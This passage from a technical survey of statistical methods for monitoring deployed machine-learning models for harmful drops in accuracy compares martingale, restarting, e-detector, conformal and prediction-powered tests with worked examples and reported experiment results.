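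If the monitor multiplies only the factors in the window, it drops earlier losses of capital and can react faster, but Ville's inequality no longer bounds the chance of a false alarm, which grows with each new stretch of data. Suppose the risk stays exactly at a ceiling of 0.10, the bet is always 0.5 and the window holds 50 cases. The product reaches 10 when at least 12 of the 50 cases are errors, which has a probability of about 0.3%. Even if the monitor checked only non-overlapping windows, the chance of a false alarm would be about 9% over 1,500 cases and above 99% over 100,000. With the full product, that chance could never exceed 10%. Short experiments would hardly reveal the difference, so the absence of false alarms in the three tasks does not show which version is safe for long use.

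The burn-in does less harm. For the first 100 labels, the monitor collects losses but cannot raise an alarm. Like checking in batches, this adds no false alarms, but a model that is bad from the start goes unreported during this time. When Timans and colleagues switched to a stream of outliers almost immediately, the average delay with single labels was about 91 steps, most of which was probably burn-in.

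A team that modifies a test in ways the proof does not cover can at least measure the effect. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, examined a conformal test martingale that controlled updates to a forecasting system, using a sliding window of 250 steps and restarting after each alarm. It raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs on exchangeable synthetic scores. On five real datasets it raised alarms in all 135 runs, whereas the textbook guarantee allows about seven. The complete system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on synthetic data without drift, because its own adjustments made the scores non-exchangeable.

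The test of Timans and colleagues does not assume exchangeability, so this failure would not affect it. But Han and Qu also advise running the deployed implementation on null data for as long as the planned deployment will last, and that advice applies to any monitor with a window. For a test of the current risk, the hardest null data are losses whose expected value is always exactly $c$.

### From a fixed ceiling to the source risk

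To test for an increase over the source risk instead of a fixed ceiling, the user can compute $U_S$ from the hold-out sample and set

$$c = U_S + \varepsilon,$$

with an alarm when $K_t$ reaches $1/\delta_T$. The null hypothesis becomes $\mu_t \le R_S + \varepsilon$ for every $t$. If $U_S$ is at least $R_S$, every current risk under this hypothesis is also at most $c$, and the wealth reaches $1/\delta_T$ with probability at most $\delta_T$. Adding the probability $\delta_S$ that $U_S$ is too low gives a total false-alarm probability of at most $\delta_S + \delta_T = \delta$, as in the proof by Podkopaev and Ramdas. The hold-out sample has to count as part of the past on which $\mu_t$ depends, which changes nothing if it is independent of the cases in use. For a relative tolerance, the ceiling is $(1+\varepsilon)\,U_S$.

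In the two-class example, the ceiling is 0.202, and with $\delta_T = 0.025$ the wealth has to reach 40. Suppose again that the risk jumps to 0.260 after 10,000 good cases. A gambler who bet nothing before the jump and then made the best bet would typically need about 380 labels, compared with about 17,000 for the monitor of the running risk. A real gambler doesn't know when the jump will happen. Bets based on estimates from the last 200 losses become positive about 113 cases after the jump on an average stream, compared with about 13,000 cases for estimates from all past losses.

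The zone of undetectable harm is still 0.177 to 0.202, because the gambler has no favourable bet when the current risk is in that range.

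## Detecting a change that comes late

In the example above, a gambler who started betting at the moment of the jump needed about 380 labels to detect it, no matter how long the model had worked well before. But nobody knows that moment in advance. One remedy is to start a new test at every observation, so that some test always begins right after the change. However, each new test adds a chance of a false alarm, and a monitor that runs for years starts many tests. How quickly such a monitor detects a change depends on which guarantee against false alarms the user wants.

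### Two guarantees against false alarms

The monitors described so far limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Research on change detection more often uses the average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when no harmful change occurs.

Suppose a hospital labels 100 cases a day. If its monitor has an average run length of 100,000 cases, the hospital can expect a false alarm about every 2.7 years in the worst case, when the model's risk stays exactly at the limit. A thousand such hospitals, restarting their monitors after each false alarm, would together get about 365 false alarms a year. If each monitor instead had at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, at most 50 of the thousand hospitals, on average, would ever get one.

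The average also doesn't show how many false alarms come early. If false alarms came at a constant rate, about 31% of the hospitals would get their first one within a year. That may not bother a hospital that can investigate an alarm in an afternoon, but it probably would bother a vendor whose product comes off the market after an alarm.

### A new test at every observation

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to turn their test into a change detector using a method that Gary Lorden published in 1971. At each case $k$, the monitor starts a new test that uses only the losses from case $k$ onwards. It raises an alarm as soon as any of these tests rejects.

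Suppose each test has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever rejecting wrongly, whatever happened before it started. Write $N^*$ for the time of the first false alarm. By then the monitor has started $N^*$ tests, and at least one of them has rejected, so

$$1 \le \mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of tests started by } N^* \text{ that ever reject}\right] \le \delta\,\mathbb{E}[N^*].$$

The average run length is therefore at least $1/\delta$. (If there is some chance that no alarm ever comes, the average is infinite and the bound holds anyway.)

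$\delta$ must therefore be much smaller than usual. The usual value of 0.05 guarantees an average of only 20 observations before a false alarm, and the hospital collects that many in less than a morning. A run length of 100,000 requires $\delta = 0.00001$, but the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. In the two-class example, with the alarm threshold at 0.202 and the best possible bets, a test that starts when the risk jumps to 0.260 needs about 310 labels to raise the alarm at $\delta = 0.05$ and about 1,200 at $\delta = 0.00001$.

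Restarting also changes the null hypothesis. The test that starts at case $k$ concerns the average risk from case $k$ onwards, and after one observation that average is the current risk at $k$. The null hypotheses of all the tests are therefore true only if the current risk never exceeds the limit. If the current risk exceeds the limit at any point, the run length is not guaranteed, even if the running risk stays acceptable.

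### One source bound for every test

Lorden's argument requires each test to keep its error probability regardless of the past, but in a risk monitor all the tests share one hold-out sample. If that sample makes $U_S$ too low, every new test uses the same low value, and thousands of restarts create thousands of chances for a false alarm.

The two kinds of error therefore need separate treatment. When $U_S$ is at least $R_S$, each test rejects wrongly with probability at most $\delta_T$, and the average run length is at least $1/\delta_T$. Averaged over all possible hold-out samples, this gives

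$$\mathbb{E}[N^*] \ge \frac{1-\delta_S}{\delta_T}.$$

With $\delta_S = 0.025$ and $\delta_T = 0.00001$, the result is 97,500, so sharing the bound does little harm on average. However, up to one in 40 hold-out samples has no guarantee, and a hospital cannot tell whether its sample is one of them.

Making $\delta_S$ tiny as well would be a mistake. If the user took $\delta = 0.00001$ and split it equally, the source margin in the example would grow from 0.025 to about 0.045 and the threshold would rise to 0.222. Detecting the jump to 0.260 would then take about 3,100 labels instead of 1,200.

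### Backward confidence sequences

In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas search for a change backward from the newest data. They begin with a simple detector that computes one ordinary confidence sequence and raises an alarm when two of its intervals no longer overlap. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most $\delta$, but after a long good period its delay grows roughly with the square root of that period's length. The dilution delay of the running risk grows in direct proportion to that length, because the running risk has to rise a fixed distance to reach the threshold. The overlap detector has no tolerance, so the running average only has to move by more than its shrinking margin of error.

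The main method removes the dependence on how long the good period lasted. At each time $n$, it computes a second confidence sequence that takes the observations from newest to oldest. Soon after a change, this backward sequence begins with a stretch of only post-change data. The monitor raises an alarm when the forward and backward sequences are inconsistent with each other.

By case $N$, the monitor has used one forward sequence and $N$ backward ones, so the probability of a false alarm by then is at most $(N+1)\delta$. Summing the probabilities of no false alarm over $N$ gives an average run length of at least $1/(2\delta) - 3/2$. Because the forward sequence is shared, it adds only one $\delta$ to the false-alarm bound, much as the shared $U_S$ adds only one $\delta_S$.

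In one of the paper's runs with $\delta = 0.01$, the mean of the data rose from 0.4 to 0.6 after 800 observations, and the alarm came at observation 863. The guarantee for that setting looks very loose, though, at 48.5 observations.

To detect harmful shifts, Shekhar and Ramdas compare upper bounds from the forward sequence with lower bounds from the backward sequences, so only an increase in the loss causes an alarm. Their demonstration uses two normally distributed classes, as in the running example, but makes them equally common. It then rotates the class centres so that the error rate rises by about 0.16. The benchmark is the model's early performance in deployment, so no hold-out sample is needed, but a model that is bad from the first day never triggers an alarm. A user with a hold-out sample could replace the forward bound with $U_S + \varepsilon$.

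If the loss rises by $\Delta$ and has variance $\sigma^2$ after the change, the bound on the expected delay is of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\Delta} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

An increase half as large thus takes about four times as long to detect, and simulations confirmed this. The result assumes that the risk before the change is known; if it isn't, the period before the change must be long enough to estimate it. Computing a new backward sequence for every observation is also slow, because the total work grows at least with the square of the stream's length.

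### E-detectors

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows how to get the benefit of restarting with one short calculation per observation. The method applies directly to the betting game against a ceiling $c$ on the current risk.

Before each observation, a new gambler joins with a capital of 1. All the gamblers make the same bet $\lambda$ on the next loss, so their total capital is

$$M_t = \bigl(1 + \lambda(Z_t - c)\bigr)\,(M_{t-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

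In the earlier example, with $c = 0.2$, a bet of 1 and the losses 1, 0, 0, 1, the gamblers' total wealth after each loss is 1.8, 2.24, 2.59 and 6.47. The gambler who started first has only 2.07 of the final 6.47.

If the current risk never exceeds $c$, no bet is favourable, so the expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of units paid in:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_N] \le \mathbb{E}[N].$$

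A process with this property is an e-detector. If the monitor raises an alarm at the first time $N$ when $M_t$ reaches $1/\delta$, then $M_N \ge 1/\delta$, and the property gives $\mathbb{E}[N] \ge 1/\delta$, the same guarantee as Lorden's. The proof does not require the cases to be independent or the risk to be constant.

Shin and colleagues also consider using the capital of the richest gambler instead of the total. This version is related to CUSUM, a standard method for known distributions. With the same threshold, the total always triggers an alarm at least as early as the maximum, so they recommend the total unless the user can calculate a lower threshold for the maximum.

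They also warn that the total can grow without any evidence. If the gamblers bet nothing, their combined capital after $t$ cases is exactly $t$, so it reaches 100,000 at case 100,000. This would happen with the bets of Timans and colleagues, which are zero while the model performs well. In the two-class example, a constant bet of 0.36 against a ceiling of 0.202 avoids the problem, because at the normal risk of 0.127 the gamblers' losses hold the total at about 36 on average.

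The best bet depends on the unknown risk after the change. Since the average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, a monitor can run many bets in parallel and average their totals. Taking the largest total would generally invalidate the guarantee. If the size of the change lies within a known range, the averaged e-detector has an expected delay of roughly $\ln(1/\delta)$ divided by the growth rate of the best bet, plus a small term that grows with the number of bets.

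Shin and colleagues tried this on the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They aimed to detect a rise in the team's average points difference from at most −1 to above 1. They assumed nothing about the distribution except that no game ends with a difference of more than 80 points. They required an average run length of at least 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons, and the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

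### Limiting false alarms for all time

An e-detector's delay does not depend on when the change comes, because it receives new capital at every step. To limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the gamblers must instead share one unit of capital. If gambler $s$ starts with $\pi_s$ and these amounts add up to 1, the gamblers' combined wealth is a single wealth process, and Ville's inequality limits its false-alarm probability to $\delta$. Shin and colleagues note that, with shared capital, the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change.

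Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove that no method can do better than logarithmic growth. Suppose the observations follow a distribution $P$ before the change and $Q$ afterwards. For any detector that limits its false-alarm probability to $\delta$ for all time, and for large $t$, some change between times $t$ and $2t$ has an expected delay of at least

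$$\frac{(1-\delta)^2}{4\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}\,\ln\frac{t}{\delta}$$

minus a term of order $\ln\ln t$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the average amount by which one observation from $Q$ raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of $Q$.

The proof divides the time from $t$ to $2t$ into $t/d$ windows of length $d$. The false-alarm probabilities of these windows sum to at most $\delta$, so at least one window has a false-alarm probability of at most $\delta d/t$. Suppose the change comes at the start of that window. For the detector to catch it within the window, an alarm there must be reasonably likely with the change, although it is very unlikely without one. The $d$ new observations must therefore supply evidence of order $\ln(t/(\delta d))$, and each supplies only $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ on average. The result holds even if the detector is given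 both distributions in advance.

To match this growth, the starting capitals must shrink as slowly as possible. Equal shares are impossible with infinitely many gamblers, and shares proportional to $1/s$ have an infinite sum. Liu and colleagues choose the shares so that all the gamblers who start after case $t$ together hold

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(t+2)}$$

of the initial capital. At $t = 0$ this is the whole unit, and the share of a single gambler $s$ is only slightly smaller than $1/s$ in order of magnitude. A gambler who starts after 10,000 cases gets about one part in 1.2 million. With $\delta = 0.025$, that gambler has to multiply the capital by 49 million, but capital grows exponentially once the bets are favourable.

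### Conditional conformal martingales

Liu and colleagues test a different null hypothesis, that the distribution of some score stays the same. If the score is a classifier's uncertainty about each image, for example, the test needs no labels. The weakness of standard conformal test martingales is that they let shifted data enter the comparison pool. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) wanted to prevent this in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, and Liu and colleagues build on their work.

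Shaer and colleagues compare each new score with a fixed reference sample of $n$ scores by computing $\hat p_t$, the share of reference scores that are no higher than the new one. If the reference sample matched the true distribution exactly, $\hat p_t$ would average 1/2 as long as nothing changed. A real sample differs slightly from the true distribution. For example, its median might lie at the true 48th percentile, so that 52% of new scores fall above it. A gambler could eventually make a lot of money by betting on this difference, even if the data never changed.

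The remedy is a charge on every bet. With probability at least $1-\delta_S$, the reference sample's cumulative distribution is nowhere further from the true one than

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_S)}{2n}}.$$

A bet $\eta_t$, positive if the gambler expects high scores and negative if low ones, then multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + \eta_t\left(\hat p_t - \tfrac12\right) - |\eta_t|\,w,$$

apart from a scaling constant. The charge $|\eta_t|\,w$ cancels any profit that an error in the reference sample could bring. For all but a share $\delta_S$ of reference samples, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most $\delta_T$. The charge has the same purpose as the margin in $U_S$, and it leaves a similar zone of undetectable changes. With 1,000 normally distributed reference scores and $\delta_S = 0.1$, $w$ is 0.039, so a rise in the mean of less than about 0.14 standard deviations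 gives the gambler no favourable bet.

On corrupted ImageNet photographs, Shaer and colleagues' method detected the change faster than a standard conformal martingale when it had at least 500 reference images. They proved a bound on the detection delay only for a change at the first observation. If the change comes late, the gambler has already lost money on many useless bets. They reduce this loss by setting small bets to zero, which requires choosing a cut-off.

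The test also misses some changes. If scores become more spread out around the same centre, $\hat p_t$ still averages 1/2. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) reports almost no power against such symmetric changes, and uses a separate statistic for dispersion to detect them.

### Measured delays

Liu and colleagues keep the charge but start a new gambler at every observation, using the starting capitals above. Each gambler holds cash until its start, then bets a weighted average of all constant bets, with each weight set by what that bet would have earned since the start. The user does not have to choose a cut-off.

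In one simulation with normally distributed scores and 1,000 reference scores, the mean rose by one standard deviation. The older test, by Shaer and colleagues, had a median delay of 24 observations when the rise came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 unshifted scores. In the late case, the restarting test detected 90% of the changes within 72 observations, while the older test needed 245. When photographs became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 observations for the restarting test and 245 for the older test.

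The restarting test has little advantage when the change comes early. In the simulations, all the methods detected an immediate rise at about the same speed. When the rise came after 125 clean photographs, the older tests were faster, because they place no bets during a warm-up period and so had lost no money.

Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected delay that grows with the logarithm of the time of the change, so their test's delay grows at the best possible rate. The bound is useful only for its growth rate, because for the simulated rise after 4,000 scores it comes to roughly 16,000 observations.

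These delays are weak evidence of how quickly a risk monitor would detect a change. The tests respond to any change in the score that moves $\hat p_t$ far enough from 1/2 on average, including one that leaves the error rate unchanged or lowers it. The simulated change was also very easy to detect, because each observation supplies 0.5 units of evidence, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, about 50 times as much as a 0–1 loss supplies in the two-class example.

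### The two-class example after 10,000 good cases

One unit of capital can also be divided among gamblers with many different starting times to monitor the risk. Each gambler bets that the risk exceeds the ceiling $c = U_S + \varepsilon = 0.202$, and the monitor raises an alarm when their total capital reaches $1/\delta_T = 40$. The total false-alarm probability is still at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$.

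When the risk jumps to 0.260, the best bet makes the logarithm of a gambler's capital grow by

$$0.26\ln\frac{0.26}{0.202} + 0.74\ln\frac{0.74}{0.798} \approx 0.0098$$

per label. Suppose the gambler who starts right after the jump has a capital of $1/t_0$. The delay is then about

$$\frac{\ln 40 + \ln t_0}{0.0098},$$

which is roughly 1,300 labels for $t_0 = 10{,}000$. The running risk takes about 13,000 cases to reach the same threshold. The next table shows other values of $t_0$. Its last column is for an e-detector with an average run length of at least 100,000.

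| Good cases before the jump | Cases until the running risk reaches 0.202 | Labels for the restarting test | Labels for the e-detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1,300 | About 1,080 | About 1,180 |
| 10,000 | About 13,000 | About 1,320 | About 1,180 |
| 100,000 | About 130,000 | About 1,550 | About 1,180 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1.3 million | About 1,790 | About 1,180 |

All of these figures are simplified. The column for the running risk ignores sampling error, and an actual alarm after 10,000 good cases would take about 17,000. The other two columns assume that the gamblers know the best bet, and learning it would probably take a few hundred more labels. A starting capital of $1/t_0$ is also slightly too high. With the shares Liu and colleagues use, the figure for 10,000 good cases becomes about 1,800. However, the calculation counts only the gambler who starts right after the jump,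 and including the capital of those who start a little earlier or later would make the alarm come sooner.

The advantage shrinks when the harm is smaller. If the share of class 1 rises only to 0.60, the risk is 0.220, which is 0.018 above the threshold. After 10,000 good cases, the restarting test then needs about 13,000 labels, while the running risk needs about 42,000.

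## Monitoring with few labels or none

The delays in the last section are measured in labels, and a hospital that pays a radiologist for each label may collect only a few a day. Unlabelled inputs cost almost nothing, so several monitors use them in place of some or all of the labels. Monitors that use no labels are limited in what they can detect.

Suppose that overnight, every case in the two-class example that would have been class 0 becomes class 1, and vice versa. The inputs look the same as before, but the error rate rises from 12.7% to 87.3%.

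A monitor that sees only inputs receives the same data with and without the swap, so the probability of an alarm is the same. If that probability is at most $\delta$ without the swap, it is at most $\delta$ with it, for any method and any number of inputs. The swap is an extreme concept shift, but the argument applies to any concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

With labels, the swap is easy to detect. A gambler making the best bet against the threshold of 0.202 multiplies the capital by 4.3 after each error, so three errors in a row are enough to push it past the alarm level of 40.

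### Synthetic labels with a correction

Zhang and colleagues developed prediction-powered risk monitoring for streams in which only a few cases have labels. A second model, the labelling model, predicts a label for every case, called the synthetic label. The deployed model's loss is $\ell$ against the true label and $\tilde\ell$ against the synthetic label.

The average of $\tilde\ell$ over many unlabelled cases has little sampling error, but it is biased because the labelling model makes mistakes. Both losses are available for the labelled cases, so these cases reveal the bias. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled cases at step $t$, the simplest corrected estimate of the risk is

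$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \tilde\ell_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \bigl(\ell_i - \tilde\ell_i\bigr).$$

The expected synthetic loss is added in the first term and subtracted in the second, so it cancels however bad the labelling model is. Suppose the true error rate is 0.26. If a poor labelling model estimates it at 0.10, the first term averages 0.10 and the second averages 0.16, which add up to 0.26. If a better model estimates it at 0.24, the terms average 0.24 and 0.02, and the sum is again 0.26. The labelled cases must be a random sample of the stream, because selective labelling would bias the correction.

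A poor labelling model adds noise instead of bias. To limit the noise, Zhang and colleagues give the synthetic labels a weight $\eta_t \ge 0$:

$$\hat R_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \ell_i \;+\; \eta_t\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \tilde\ell_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \tilde\ell_i\right).$$

The bracket has an expected value of zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight. A weight of zero ignores the synthetic labels, and a weight of one gives the simple estimate above. The weight with the smallest variance is

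$$\eta^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, \tilde\ell)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\ell)}.$$

If $\rho$ is the correlation between the true and synthetic losses, this weight multiplies the variance of the plain labelled average by

$$1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N}.$$

With 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, a perfect labelling model reduces the variance to a sixteenth of its original value, as if all 16 cases had true labels. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 40%, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it only to 77%.

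The labelling model therefore helps to the extent that it detects the deployed model's mistakes. If the deployed model labels its own inputs, the labels always match its predictions, so every synthetic 0–1 loss is zero and there is no benefit. With a squared loss on the predicted probabilities, self-labelling can help, because the synthetic loss is larger when the model is less confident.

### Why the weight may use only past data

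The best weight depends on an unknown covariance and variance. Zhang and colleagues estimate both using only the previous 60 steps, so the weight $\eta_t$ is fixed given the past, and the terms with the synthetic losses still cancel on average.

If the weight could depend on the current data, the estimate could be biased. For example, if a monitor set $\eta_t = 1$ whenever the bracket was positive and $\eta_t = 0$ otherwise, the synthetic labels could only raise the estimate. The estimate would then be too high on average and could cause false alarms.

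The monitor then applies the conjugate-mixture bound to the estimates $\hat R_1, \hat R_2, \ldots$ to get $L_t$. It computes $U_S$ from labelled and unlabelled source cases, using the same correction. The alarm rule and its guarantee are the same as with true labels, and the guarantee requires no assumption about the quality of the labelling model.

### The price of a wider range

A loss lies between 0 and 1, but $\hat R_t$ can lie between $-\eta_t$ and $1 + \eta_t$. The bound requires values between 0 and 1, so the monitor has to compress the estimates by a factor of $1 + 2\eta_{\max}$, where $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest weight the user permits. This also compresses the distance between the risk and the alarm threshold. If $\eta_{\max} = 1$, the range of the estimates and this distance both shrink to a third of their original size.

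The variance shrinks by the square of the factor, which offsets most of the loss when the violation is small. For larger violations, the wider range has a noticeable cost. Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the delay when the risk is too high from the start. With margin $\Delta$ between the risk and the threshold, variance $v$ of the estimate, and a fixed weight $\eta$, the delay is

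$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta_T)}{\dfrac{\lambda\Delta}{1+2\eta} - \dfrac{\psi(\lambda)\,v}{(1+2\eta)^2}},$$

where $\lambda$ and $\psi$ are as in the empirical-Bernstein bounds. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the delay with true labels only.

In the two-class example, suppose the risk is 0.260, the threshold is 0.202, $\delta_T = 0.025$, and each step has one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. With the best $\lambda$, the monitor needs about 500 steps using true labels alone. If synthetic errors are as common as true ones and have a correlation of 0.8 with them, it needs about 360 steps. It would need only about 250 if the wider range did not slow it down. At a correlation of 0.5, the synthetic labels save only about 25 steps, and below about 0.4 they make the monitor slower.

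### Results on images and questions

Zhang and colleagues compared their prediction-powered monitor with the labelled monitor in the two tests described earlier, both with $\delta = 0.25$. At each step, the prediction-powered monitor received 15 unlabelled cases in addition to the labelled case.

In the test with increasingly noisy CIFAR-10 images, a much deeper network trained on the same data supplied the synthetic labels. The risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, after using about 760 labelled and 11,400 unlabelled images, while the monitor using only true labels raised one at about step 800. When the test used the squared loss and the deployed network supplied the synthetic labels, the prediction-powered alarm also came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

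In the question-answering test, the deployed model was a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, and the harder questions were ones a larger model had failed to answer. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530.

The next table shows how the alarm time in this test depended on the labelling model.

| Labelling model | Alarm with a fixed weight of 1 | Alarm with the estimated weight |
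|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1, the strongest labelling model in the test, the delay after step 280 was about 170 steps instead of 250. With the weakest model, a fixed weight of 1 saved almost nothing, while the estimated weight still saved about 20 steps. In further image tests with inaccurate labelling models, a fixed weight could be slower than true labels alone, and the estimated weight did about as well as true labels alone.

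Even perfect synthetic labels could remove only part of the delay, because they reduce the sampling error but not the dilution of the running risk.

Some systems produce a few true labels automatically. A wireless transmitter, for example, regularly sends pilot symbols that the receiver knows in advance. Zhang and colleagues simulated a receiver that checked its decoding against one additional pilot per block and treated 32 data symbols as unlabelled. The receiver also generated the synthetic labels, which again made the alarm sound earlier on average.

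### Predicting errors without labels

Amoukou and colleagues use no labels after deployment. They train a second model, the error estimator, on labelled source data to predict the size of the deployed model's error from the input. If the predicted errors simply replace the true losses, the lower bound is not guaranteed to be correct. In their experiments on tabular data, the estimators explained only about 10% to 26% of the variance of the errors.

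A poor estimator may still rank cases well enough to separate large errors from small ones. Amoukou and colleagues therefore set two thresholds on labelled source data, one for which true errors count as high and one for which predicted errors make the monitor flag a case. They try a grid of pairs of thresholds, keep those for which at most 20% of the flagged source cases have a low true error, and choose the pair that flags the largest share of high-error cases.

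For case $i$ in deployment, write $h_i$ for the probability of a high error, $a_i$ for the probability of a flag, $b_i$ for the probability of a false flag (a flag on a case with a low error), and $q_i$ for the probability of a missed high error. Then

$$h_i = a_i - b_i + q_i.$$

Write $\bar h_t$, $\bar a_t$, $\bar b_t$ and $\bar q_t$ for the averages over the first $t$ cases, and $h_S$, $a_S$ and $b_S$ for the values on the source. The monitor can estimate $\bar a_t$ by counting flags, but it can't estimate $\bar b_t$ or $\bar q_t$ without labels. Amoukou and colleagues drop $\bar q_t$, which is never negative, and replace $\bar b_t$ with its source value:

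$$\bar h_t \;\ge\; \bar a_t - \bar b_t \;\ge\; \bar a_t - b_S.$$

The second step assumes that, on average since deployment, false flags are no more common than they were on the source. The lower bound is the share of flagged cases so far, minus the share of false flags in the source sample, minus a margin for each. If this bound exceeds an upper bound on $h_S$ by more than $\varepsilon$, the monitor raises an alarm. If the assumption holds, the false-alarm probability is at most $\delta$. The null hypothesis now concerns the frequency of high errors instead of the average loss.

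To see what can go wrong, suppose a monitor in the two-class example counts every wrong prediction as a high error. It flags a case whenever the predictor gives its chosen class a probability below 70%, which happens when $x_1$ is between 0.13 and 0.97. The share of class 1 later rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

| Share of all cases | Source | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15.4% | 25.0% |
| False flags | 9.3% | 14.0% |
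| Missed errors | 6.6% | 14.9% |
| All errors | 12.7% | 26.0% |

The assumption fails because false flags rise by almost five percentage points. The bound is still valid, because the missed errors more than offset the false flags, but it is loose. Even with unlimited data it reaches only $0.250 - 0.093 = 0.157$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it would never trigger an alarm, even though the error rate has doubled.

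This rule would also fail the 20% limit on false flags. With the 0–1 loss, no flagging rule could meet it here, because the predictor is at most 50% likely to be wrong on any source input. The method is better suited to models that do badly on recognisable kinds of input, such as the celebrity-photograph network that did badly on blond men.

### A second test with more power

Because the first bound is loose, Amoukou and colleagues propose a second test. It compares the same lower bound with the frequency of flagged high errors on the source, $a_S - b_S$, instead of the frequency of all high errors. In the example, this lowers the benchmark from 0.127 to 0.061. The bound of 0.157 exceeds it by 0.096, so the test would raise an alarm with enough data.

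The false flags cancel in this comparison:

$$(\bar a_t - b_S) - (a_S - b_S) = \bar a_t - a_S.$$

Apart from the margins, the second test therefore checks whether the share of flagged cases has risen by more than $\varepsilon$. The labels only help to choose the thresholds. If the assumption about false flags holds, an alarm is evidence that flagged high errors have become more common, but high errors overall may not have. If errors only moved from unflagged to flagged cases, the test could correctly reject its null hypothesis even though the model was no worse.

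The main experiments use the second test. On the 7,273 artificial shifts in tabular data described earlier, it had an average power of 0.83, and 11% of its alarms were false. Using predicted errors directly as losses gave a power of 0.67, and 41% of the alarms were false. These figures are not entirely comparable, because Amoukou and colleagues judged each method against its own version with true labels. By that standard, 2,971 shifts were harmful for the second test and 1,218 for the method that used predicted errors directly. The original, looser test had fewer false alarms but much less power, and it detected no shifts in the California housing data.

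The experiment on natural shifts used American census data from the Folktables collection. For each state, the researchers trained a classifier on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to data from the other states for 2014 to 2018. A shift counted as harmful if the model's measured error exceeded its error on the calibration data by any amount. The second test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The shift began at observation 3,300, and the average alarm came at observation 3,727. A method that used the predicted errors directly detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

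The second test therefore missed more than half of the harmful shifts, although with a tolerance of zero some of those were probably too small to matter.

### Checking the assumption and the bound

Amoukou and colleagues checked their assumption with labels that the monitor did not use. It held in only about half of the shifts, both artificial and natural. In the other half, the excess of false flags was often below one percentage point, and they argue that violations this small have little effect.

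Whether that is true depends on the tolerance. An excess of 0.01 can make the lower bound too high by 0.01. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the first test's guarantee then covers models whose frequency of high errors has risen by at most 0.04, which a user could accept. With $\varepsilon = 0$, as in the experiments, the guarantee does not cover even an unchanged model, and a long enough stream could cause a false alarm. In deployment, the user doesn't know the size of the excess.

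The guarantee also needs a confidence sequence that covers a drifting average, because the probability of a flag changes when the data do. The main text of the paper names the predictably mixed empirical-Bernstein sequence, which assumes a common mean. The appendix gives a different formula, centred on the ordinary average of the observations, with a margin of

$$c_\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\hat V_t \ln\ln \hat V_t}}{t},$$

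where $\hat V_t$ measures past variation as in the conjugate-mixture bound, and $c_\alpha$ depends on the permitted error. The appendix describes this as a bound for the average of the expected values, which is what drifting data require. The two descriptions contradict each other, and the appendix gives $c_\alpha$ only up to a constant factor. A user can avoid the problem by using the conjugate-mixture bound, as Schirmer and colleagues do.

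### Models that adapt themselves

Test-time adaptation changes a deployed model using unlabelled inputs. One such method, TENT, adjusts the network's normalisation layers after each batch so that its predictions become more confident. This often helps with noisy images, but it can also make a model confidently wrong. In the worst case, the model gives every input the same label.

An error estimator trained on the original model may not suit the adapted one. Schirmer and colleagues therefore flag cases by the current model's uncertainty, which is one minus the highest probability it gives to any class. If the probabilities are calibrated, this is the chance of an error. The monitor also works with uncalibrated probabilities, as long as a threshold on the uncertainty separates most errors from most correct predictions.

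For the 0–1 loss, the lower bound is again $\bar a_t - b_S$, but the assumption is weaker because Schirmer and colleagues keep the missed errors that Amoukou and colleagues dropped:

$$\bar b_t \le b_S + \bar q_t.$$

False flags can become more common without invalidating the bound, as long as the increase is no larger than the share of errors that the monitor misses. In the two-class example, false flags reach 14.0% after the shift, below the limit of $9.3\% + 14.9\% = 24.2\%$. Since $\bar h_t = \bar a_t - \bar b_t + \bar q_t$, this condition holds exactly when $\bar h_t \ge \bar a_t - b_S$, so no weaker assumption would make the same bound valid.

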